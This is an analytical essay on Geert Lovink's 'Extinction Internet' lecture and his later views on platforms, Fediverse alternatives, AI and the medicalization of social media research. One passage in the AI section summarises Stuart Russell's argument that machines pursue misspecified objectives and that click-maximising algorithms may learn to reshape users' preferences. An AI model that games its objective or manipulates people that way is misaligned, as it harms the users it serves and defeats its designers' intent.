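Stiegler's contributory economy might have helped pay for the work Lovink asks for. Stiegler wanted to pay people for developing and sharing knowledge that the market doesn't reward. His model was the French insurance scheme for performing artists, who can draw benefits between engagements if they have worked at least 507 hours in a year. Under a similar scheme, someone who maintains a neighbourhood's server could earn an income from that work. Lovink adds peer-to-peer payments and hopes the system will redistribute wealth locally and globally, but he doesn't say who would fund it. In his 2024 essay, he turns to a smaller idea from Emanuele Braga in Milan, self-managed common funds that come without conditions. Lovink says there that technological sovereignty starts with earning one's own revenue.

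Lovink wants artists to help revive the imagination, which he thinks has collapsed. He asks them to investigate and map evidence of power, though he calls this only a beginning, and to dream up "provocatypes", presumably prototypes meant to provoke. He also invokes hauntology, a word Mark Fisher took from Derrida and used to describe how futures that people once expected but never got continue to haunt the present. Stiegler's unfinished network would be a good example. A more playful example is the Facebook Museum, a temporary booth that the media arts organisation SETUP installed in Utrecht's central station. Lovink recommended it to de Angelis as an inspiration.

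Lovink was less hopeful about artists when he spoke to Scolari eight months after the lecture. He said they could do little to help alternatives grow except attack the logic of capitalism, and that "perhaps it is time we admit that we've got enough utopias". He thought the missing element was "middleware", meaning small and medium-sized cultural institutions that could spread a prototype. This is awkward for his main thesis that collective imagination has collapsed, because if there are enough utopias, the shortage is of money and organisation.

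### A tenants' association leaves Facebook

Suppose an association of sixty households wants to give up its Facebook group. It first has to rent a small server or join one that somebody else runs. Either way, someone has to maintain the server. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*, describes this as largely volunteer work that can suddenly become urgent. In October 2026, administrators rushed to protect their servers from a flaw in the programming language PHP, and one server, Bonn.social, temporarily shut down. Administrators of another, TechHub, had to deal with spam from accounts that attackers had taken over, but couldn't simply ban them all because they belonged to legitimate users. The association would need at least two people who can handle such problems, so that one can cover when the other is away.

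Mastodon would be an odd choice for the tenants, because they need to work together more than they need followers. They could use three tools from Lovink's list of alternatives: CryptPad for documents, Jitsi for video meetings and Signal for urgent messages. He concedes that social networking tools have "proved difficult to crack", so the tenants would probably end up with several programs instead of one.

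That makes the interface matter more. Some tenants will never learn three new programs, and a weekly email summary might serve them better than any app. Even experienced developers struggle with interfaces. Mastodon redesigned its own for version 5, released in October 2026, and Tsai (2026), in *Mastodon 5*, complains that the new reply window covers the post he is answering.

If each household pays €2 a month, the association has €1,440 a year. That should cover a small server but not anyone's wages. Lovink's own institute has had to find a similar solution. According to the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, he and his team prepared for his retirement by working to turn the institute into an independent association, and invited people to join or contribute money.

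The tenants also have to decide who may remove a post, who holds the passwords and what happens when the volunteers quit. They can elect moderators, which Facebook doesn't require. They would do well to follow Lovink and Rossiter in agreeing in advance when to split or close the group.

None of this helps a new tenant who looks for the association on Facebook. Lovink's 2024 essay discusses Reclaim the Tech, an Italian movement, as a new generation's answer to these problems, but the movement has the same difficulty. It was then using a website and a Telegram group, and Luca Recano, one of the organisers, told Lovink that the network was not technologically self-sufficient. The essay acknowledges how hard it is to abandon platforms where friends are still "trapped". The tenants would probably leave a notice on Facebook linking to their new site, and some of their neighbours would never click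 on it.

### Whose alternatives?

In the Eurozine essay, Lovink also lists Telegram and the translation service DeepL as alternatives, alongside Wikipedia and Linux. Private companies own Telegram and DeepL. A company owns Jitsi too, but anyone can run Jitsi's code on another server, so its users can leave the company and keep the tool. Telegram doesn't release its server software, so if it changes its rules, a group must accept them or start again elsewhere. That makes Telegram a platform by Lovink's own standard.

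By July 2023 he had also become scornful of the word "decentralized". He told Scolari that there were fewer and fewer ways to run an independent server, and that talk of decentralised services had become a farce: "Yes, decentralized inside AWS, Google and Microsoft." AWS is the Amazon business that rents out computing power. Signal, which isn't decentralised, also depends on AWS, and an AWS failure disrupted it on 20 October 2025.

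Lovink proposes a modular approach in which people adapt tools and models to local circumstances and new institutions help spread them. He insists that scaling up does not mean centralising control. This partly reconciles his wish for tools that scale with his distrust of central power. For example, a thousand tenants' associations could use the same software without any of them having to grow. But someone would still have to maintain the software and fix its security flaws, and all the associations would depend on them. Linux and Wikipedia also have centres of this kind, but their users have some protection because they can copy the work and continue it elsewhere. Lovink's programme would be clearer if he made that a requirement.

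He was still looking for solutions in 2026. The announcement for his April lecture in Zurich, *From Platform Brutality to Social Media Alternatives* (Lovink, 2026), acknowledges that open source and free software are not enough, and raises the question of whether stacktivists can speed up their plans for public infrastructure.

### The alternatives in 2026

Lovink gave his inaugural lecture during an exodus from Twitter, 22 days after Elon Musk completed his purchase of the company. Birchler (2026), in *Why does this chart just go down?*, finds that Mastodon gained more than two million active users in the 31 days after the purchase. The purchase was much the kind of shock that Lovink now thinks is needed to make people move at the same time, but many of them didn't stay. By the following summer Mastodon had about 1.1 million active users. It gained users again when Twitter restricted access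 to posts, and has since declined slowly. Birchler, who likes Mastodon, concludes that many people have tried it and almost none stay.

The Fediverse as a whole may be doing slightly better. Hubert (2026) reports that the tracking site FediDB showed just over 1.3 million monthly users in October 2026, seemingly more than a year earlier, though he complains that good long-term data don't exist. That is about one in every 4,800 internet users, based on ITU's estimate of 6.3 billion.

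Bluesky, which a company runs on an open protocol, is larger, with 2.74 million active accounts in the week of 9–15 November, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky this week* (2026). But its monthly active users have fallen by more than half from their peak, as Rojas (2026) reports in *A decentralized rival gained 10 million users in two months*, while Meta's Threads has passed 147 million daily users. Bluesky's protocol lets people keep their accounts with an independent host and use the service as normal. Of the 138,076 accounts opened that week, 4,357, or about 3 per cent, were with such a host. Nearly everyone goes to the company even though the design lets them spread out, which is what Musiani warned about.

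European alternatives are even smaller. Eurosky, a European host for Bluesky accounts, had 40,302 accounts in mid-November. W Social, a European rival to X, had 4,289 active accounts in October, according to a count cited by Kelber (2026), a former German data protection commissioner who calls the service a PR machine. Lovink also recommends Francesca Bria's EuroStack, an initiative to rebuild Europe's technology from data centres to apps, but a tenants' association can't switch to it yet.

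European law could hinder the services that do exist. Hof argues that the proposed EU KIDS Act assumes that a single operator controls a network's data, sign-ups, apps and algorithm. No single operator controls all of these in the Fediverse, so he thinks the Fediverse could not comply with the current proposal, even though it is much closer than the big platforms to the plural internet that the European Commission says it wants.

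## How have readers responded, and what has Lovink said since?

"Extinction Internet" has appeared in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and German, but much of the discussion comes from people close to Lovink's intellectual circle, such as members of the nettime mailing list, interviewers who share his references and a few readers who reviewed it online. They mostly accept his diagnosis but disagree about what should follow from it.

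Lovink's lecture has three reviews on BookWyrm, a social network for readers. One reviewer did not understand at least half of it but found "bits of genius" in the rest. The reviewer also said it had changed their view of where the internet is heading more than any other text, but would not recommend seeking it out. Another would recommend it only to people already interested in network theory. The third compared Lovink's "steady march of aphorisms" to the philosopher Theodor Adorno's writing, and quoted a passage that ends with a call for tools that "decolonize, redistribute value, conspire and organize".

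### Inventing instead of criticising

The American cultural critic Brian Holmes picked out the same words on nettime, on the day Lovink announced the lecture there. In *Re: Extinction Internet*, Holmes (2022) agrees that capital colonised the open internet, first through social media, then through platform labour and finally through blockchain. But he has had enough of critique, which he describes as "wandering contemplatively from ruin to ruin", and says it is time to invent things. He admits that new tools won't attract the rush of people that corporate money once did, but he expects a different rush, driven by hope, solidarity, outrage and fear of climate change.

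This is less of an objection than it sounds, because Lovink also asks people to build, and Holmes says he loves the phrase Lovink uses to ask. The rush is more doubtful, because outrage may bring volunteers to a project in its first month, but Stiegler's network stalled for lack of steady money, not enthusiasm.

The next morning, the writer Bronac Ferran replied in a second *Re: Extinction Internet* (Ferran, 2022), which describes reading the lecture and then opening a book at random. The book came out of a 2014 conference that Mark Fisher had helped to convene, and the page was from a chapter by the media theorist Anna Munster. Munster reports Lovink asking where the economic and political analysis of Google was. She shares his question but wants to ask at the same time about "neural micro politics" and how these connect with the larger economic forces. For example, a phone buzzes and its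 owner looks at it before deciding to, and a company sells that moment of attention to an advertiser. Munster wants to explain why the owner looks as well as the sale, which political economy explains.

Her criticism applies better to Lovink in 2014 than in 2022, when he had already spent five years writing about users' mental states. But he never settled how far to trust brain science. In an interview published about six weeks after the lecture, he told Sbordoni (2023) that distraction and restlessness are "neuroscientific realities". By July 2026, his advice to Çolak in *Beyond the Platform* was "to hell with the brain!"

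### Does studying collapse help?

When Sbordoni raised Lovink's doubts about analysis as a route to political change, Lovink went further and said that the analysis itself might now put people in "a dangerous state of mind, one which will not lead us out". He was thinking of Fisher and Stiegler, who both took their own lives, and said he wanted to talk about suicide as a metaphor for what happens to people who look too long into the abyss.

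Their deaths are poor evidence for this, because two cases can't show what studying collapse does to people, and Fisher had suffered from depression since his teens. But the worry is still reasonable, since someone who finishes a book about collapse and has nothing to join may feel worse. Lovink's remedy is for new social movements to come together, debate and gain experience of organising.

He has given different answers about whether young people will do this. He told Sbordoni that a revolution by the younger generations was not very likely, because underground culture can no longer develop in opposition to the mainstream. In November 2025 he told de Angelis (2026) that he was confident Generation Z would be able to revolt. Eight months later he complained to Çolak that the West had seen no youth revolts for at least fifteen years.

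### Beauty in the breakdown

The lecture closes with the line "There is beauty in the breakdown", and Lin asked Lovink what kind of beauty he meant. He answered that a breakdown comes after a long period of denial, suffering and coping, and that its beauty lies in the promise of a new beginning. He wants an end to the dread of social media and to audits, meetings and targets. He conceded that there may be no beauty at the bottom of the abyss and that "it is just black", but added that black is also the anarchists' colour. Lin had also asked whether he was a pessimist by design, and he replied that his brain may be a pessimist but his heart remains an optimist.

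Lin refers readers to a 2023 paper by Kurtov in the same journal, *Russia and Europe: The Culture of Breakages and the Culture of Repairs*. Lovink's answer leaves out the possibility raised by the second half of that title, that people can also repair what has broken.

Lin's own challenge drew on a childhood in a village with no buses or trains, where people walked across mountains in bad shoes. When Lin's feet bled, the advice was to make up a story in which the feet weren't there. Lin asked Lovink whether a new beginning means giving up such stories, or giving up walking and taking the train; that is, whether people need a better account of their situation or better infrastructure. Lovink talked instead about China's growth and future climate migrants, and concluded that new beginnings would be those that produce powerful stories about climate migration. Infrastructure would have been a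 better answer, since Lovink wants to rebuild the internet from the cables up.

He also told Lin that dramatic world events would push people to come together in ways nobody can yet imagine. His later remark to de Angelis, that people will leave the platforms only during a shock, reflects the same hope. The pandemic is a counterexample, since Lovink himself told Scolari that dependence on the internet rose to an all-time high during Covid. That shock isolated people and left them with little except their screens. A shock that took down the platforms might work differently, but Lovink doesn't say which kind he means.

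By 2026 Lovink was less inclined to see beauty in any of this. In June he said in a Dutch interview for his faculty's newsletter, *Geert Lovink blikt terug op ruim twintig jaar netwerkcultuur* (Wijhenke, 2026), that everyone is waiting for a sudden collapse that isn't coming. In July he told Çolak he feared that coming crises and wars would be what frees people to reinvent their media. He called this "a sad conclusion", because people should have managed it without so much violence and misery.

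In the newsletter interview, Lovink also came close to retracting his prediction, publicised by the University of Amsterdam in 2022, that people would turn away from the internet. When Wijhenke asked whether the optimist or the pessimist in him had been right, he chose the pessimist. He said that he and his colleagues had perhaps had a naive faith in users. They had expected people to get fed up with Facebook and Google at some point, but the opposite happened. He now thinks that millions of Dutch people no longer enjoy social media but depend on it too much to leave. This view fits the evidence on use better than his prediction did.

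### AI as "the perfect distraction"

OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days after the lecture. In the passage that the third BookWyrm reviewer quoted, the image generator DALL-E is one more app in a list with TikTok, Zoom and BeReal. Another reviewer thought Lovink would have said much more about AI if he had spoken a few months later, because AI fits many of his predictions.

Lovink first responded with irritation. In July 2023 he told Scolari that AI is "the perfect distraction", meant to keep attention away from the question of who owns the platforms. He complained, justifiably, that journalists immediately took up the calls for a moratorium on AI, while critics had struggled to interest them in content moderators' working conditions, the mining of rare metals in Congo and electronic waste. He mentioned in passing that AI is "supposedly" going to be an existential threat, but gave no reason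 to think it isn't one.

The strongest reply is that some of the problems AI raises would remain if its owners changed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already made this case in *Human Compatible* (2019). Designers give a machine an objective, but they can rarely write down everything they care about, and a capable machine will pursue the objective at the expense of whatever they left out. One of Russell's examples is social media, where companies built algorithms to select posts that people would click on. He argues that such algorithms can learn to change people's preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. A users' cooperative that took over the company and kept the algorithm would have the same problem.

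Lovink could answer that a cooperative would have no reason to maximise clicks. That is a good answer for social media, and it supports his focus on ownership. It is less useful to a public hospital that gives an AI system a sensible task in good faith and gets a result nobody wanted. Ownership still matters there, because the owner decides whether to switch the system off, and a company racing its competitors has reasons not to. But the hospital also needs to know how to make the system do what its staff intended, and a change of ownership would not provide that knowledge.

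### A strike by data

Lovink himself proposes a "planetary data strike", in which people would withhold their data to show what the intelligence of AI systems is worth without it. He says AI companies trained their systems on people's texts and images, and asks whether anyone, including Wikipedia, consented. Wikipedia is a weak example because its licence lets anyone reuse the text, even commercially, if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. It would be better to ask whether AI companies meet those conditions.

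A strike would also face practical obstacles. AI companies already have copies of what people published in the past, and they wouldn't notice if one person stopped publishing. The owners of large websites and archives have more to withhold, but some, including Reddit and News Corp, chose to sign licensing deals with AI companies in 2024.

In his 2024 essay, Lovink asks whether the internet is "dead inside", with bots and AI generating data that generate more data. He writes that the system no longer needs human input, and says he introduced Extinction Internet in line with this idea. That stretches the term from its 2022 meaning, that people could no longer imagine a different internet, towards an internet that carries on without people.

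The new picture also undermines the strike, because people have nothing to withhold from a system that needs no human input. A strike would hurt the system only if it still needs people. That is more likely, since advertisers need human customers and AI companies would hardly pay for archives of human writing if they had no use for it.

Lovink knows that his argument is close to the "dead internet theory", which began to circulate widely in 2021. According to this theory, bots produce most online content and algorithms select it to manipulate the population. Wikipedia calls it a conspiracy theory, and Lovink worries that paranoid fantasy and serious criticism of platforms are getting "dangerously close". He could separate them by distinguishing the question of how much content machines produce, which researchers can try to estimate, from the claim that somebody planned it to keep people docile.

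By the end of the essay, he has broadened the data strike into collective refusal, "in particular regarding AI". He adds that people who refuse must do so publicly and may suffer personally for it.

By 2026 Lovink no longer treated AI as a distraction. He told Çolak that it had begun to weaken Google's hold on search and was eliminating middle-management jobs. He also said his own school was "in tatters" because of it. He told Wijhenke that AI in education is a *sterfhuisconstructie*, a Dutch term for a way of winding up a failing business. He thinks colleges will train students to abolish their own jobs, and then the courses will close too.

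He also thinks AI is in a bubble, and says that nobody knows what will remain after it bursts, just as nobody knew with the dotcom boom. In the same interview, he explains that social media grew out of what the dotcom boom left behind, including fibre-optic cable that had to be used for something. Investors lost fortunes, but the technology still spread, under fewer owners. The comparison should worry him more than it seems to, because an AI crash could leave cheap data centres for the surviving companies to buy.

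### From exodus to dismantling

Lovink's book *Platform Brutality* came out in September 2025. The Institute of Network Cultures' announcement, *Out Now* (2025), says the book's central thesis is that social media "no longer just distracts—it wounds". It gives the remedy as "the dismantling of the platform principle itself" and rules out regulation. The title draws on the political theorist Achille Mbembe, who uses "brutality" to describe how present-day capitalism extracts and destroys.

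The violence he means is remote and hard to see. He described to de Angelis a sliding scale that starts when someone creates a profile and a company sorts them by nationality, race or face, and can end in expulsion or even extermination. As an example, he cited a report by the news site 404 Media that Google hosted a facial recognition app local police could use to identify immigrants, while removing apps that warned people about immigration officers.

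This sharpens his 2022 warning about mortgages and travel, and adds an American case in which software on a company's app store supports the state's use of force. It also makes the warning harder to check. In 2022, he predicted that people would lose a loan because of what they had posted. Now he suggests they may lose a home loan, a visa or a job without ever finding out why, so a lack of complaints would no longer be evidence against his warning. Auditors could still test such a system by submitting pairs of applications that differ in only one respect, but he doesn't propose this.

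De Angelis raised the best objection to leaving the platforms, that much of the dissent over Gaza circulated there because mainstream coverage was so biased. Lovink declined to tell people in hardship how to communicate. He blamed the practice of tying everything people post to their identity, and called for encrypted, anonymous delivery. His mother, as a teenager, had smuggled resistance newspapers by bicycle in Nazi-occupied Breda, and he grew up learning to fight registration and central databases. Encryption would protect the sender, but it wouldn't give a witness in Gaza the audience of millions that the platforms offered.

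He is not consistent about dismantling, either. Three years earlier he had told Sbordoni that the left still needed a proper debate about taking over infrastructure and logistics, and about central planning. In June 2026 he told Wijhenke that he did not want to abolish social media. He wanted to remove likes, followers, news and constant interruptions, and called the interruptions a design fault. A law could require most of that without dismantling anything. The proposal is good, but it is the kind of reform he dismissed in 2022.

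Lovink gave his farewell lecture at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences on 3 September 2026. The university's advance notice, *Farewell lecture by Geert Lovink* (2026), gives the lecture's title as "In Defense of Media" and its main question as whether social media are media at all. Lovink (2026) opens the text on his blog by saying that the platforms' stagnation has brought the internet back to its military origin. He now calls earlier data extraction "innocent", though he criticized it more harshly at the time, and writes that it has given way to technology bosses who side with Donald Trump and the US immigration agency ICE.

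Lovink's July conversation with Çolak helps to explain the title. He said that media make stories out of the world's chaos by selecting, filtering and slowing down information. He recalled that the Canadian theorist Arthur Kroker predicted in the 1990s that media would become extinct because they are too slow. Lovink wants to save that slowness, which is a more definite aim than he gave designers in 2022, when he told them to stop optimising. He was not defending newspapers, since he also said he felt no pity for journalists who had looked down on the internet for decades.

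### "We are not sick"

On 9 October 2026 Lovink published "White-coat Authority: Notes on the Medicalization of Social Media Research" on his blog. He begins by calling it sad that the medical establishment should decide the future of the media. He puts "addiction", "anxiety" and "harm" in inverted commas because he distrusts them as ways of framing the problem.

In July he had named two opponents, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Candice Odgers. Haidt argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in mental illness among teenagers, and Odgers replies that the evidence doesn't show this. Lovink told Çolak that both had fallen into the same trap, because they were arguing about patients. He urged people to "refuse to be labeled a patient" and said, "We are not sick."

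The slogan "We Are Not Sick" is older than the lecture. It is the name of Lovink's music project, and he said in School of Commons' *An Interview with Geert Lovink* that he does not believe in "the medicalization of everything". Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Media contributions* (2021) apparently dates the interview to July 2021. He wished everyone could take time off to recover, but he put his faith in organisation and revolt.

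Still, Lovink has often used medical vocabulary himself. In the Eurozine essay, he called this an era of "distraction, exhaustion and anxiety", without putting those words in inverted commas, and in 2023 he told Scolari that the mental damage done to young people was "my topic". He told de Angelis that addiction is real. He later told Wijhenke that he had always tried to avoid the word, just after describing the design of social media as addictive. He was more relaxed about memory, and in his conversation with Lin he treated "radical forgetting" as a possible way out for people who won't delete their apps.

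The most charitable reading is that Lovink accepts that users are suffering but objects to doctors defining the problem as a condition of the user, because this makes recovery the user's job and lets the company leave its product unchanged. He complains that governments are policing teenagers instead of regulating platforms. Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, partly fits this description, since it leaves the feed unchanged for everyone older, although it fines companies rather than children.

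But medical evidence can also lead to changes in a product. Research on lead poisoning helped persuade governments to take lead out of petrol. Findings about likes or endless feeds could similarly support the design changes Lovink wants.

He makes this harder for himself by also telling people to avoid social scientists, "with their data and methods", and to become "incalculable". In June he had said that platforms have a greater mental impact on younger people. That may well be true, but checking it would require someone to measure the impact.
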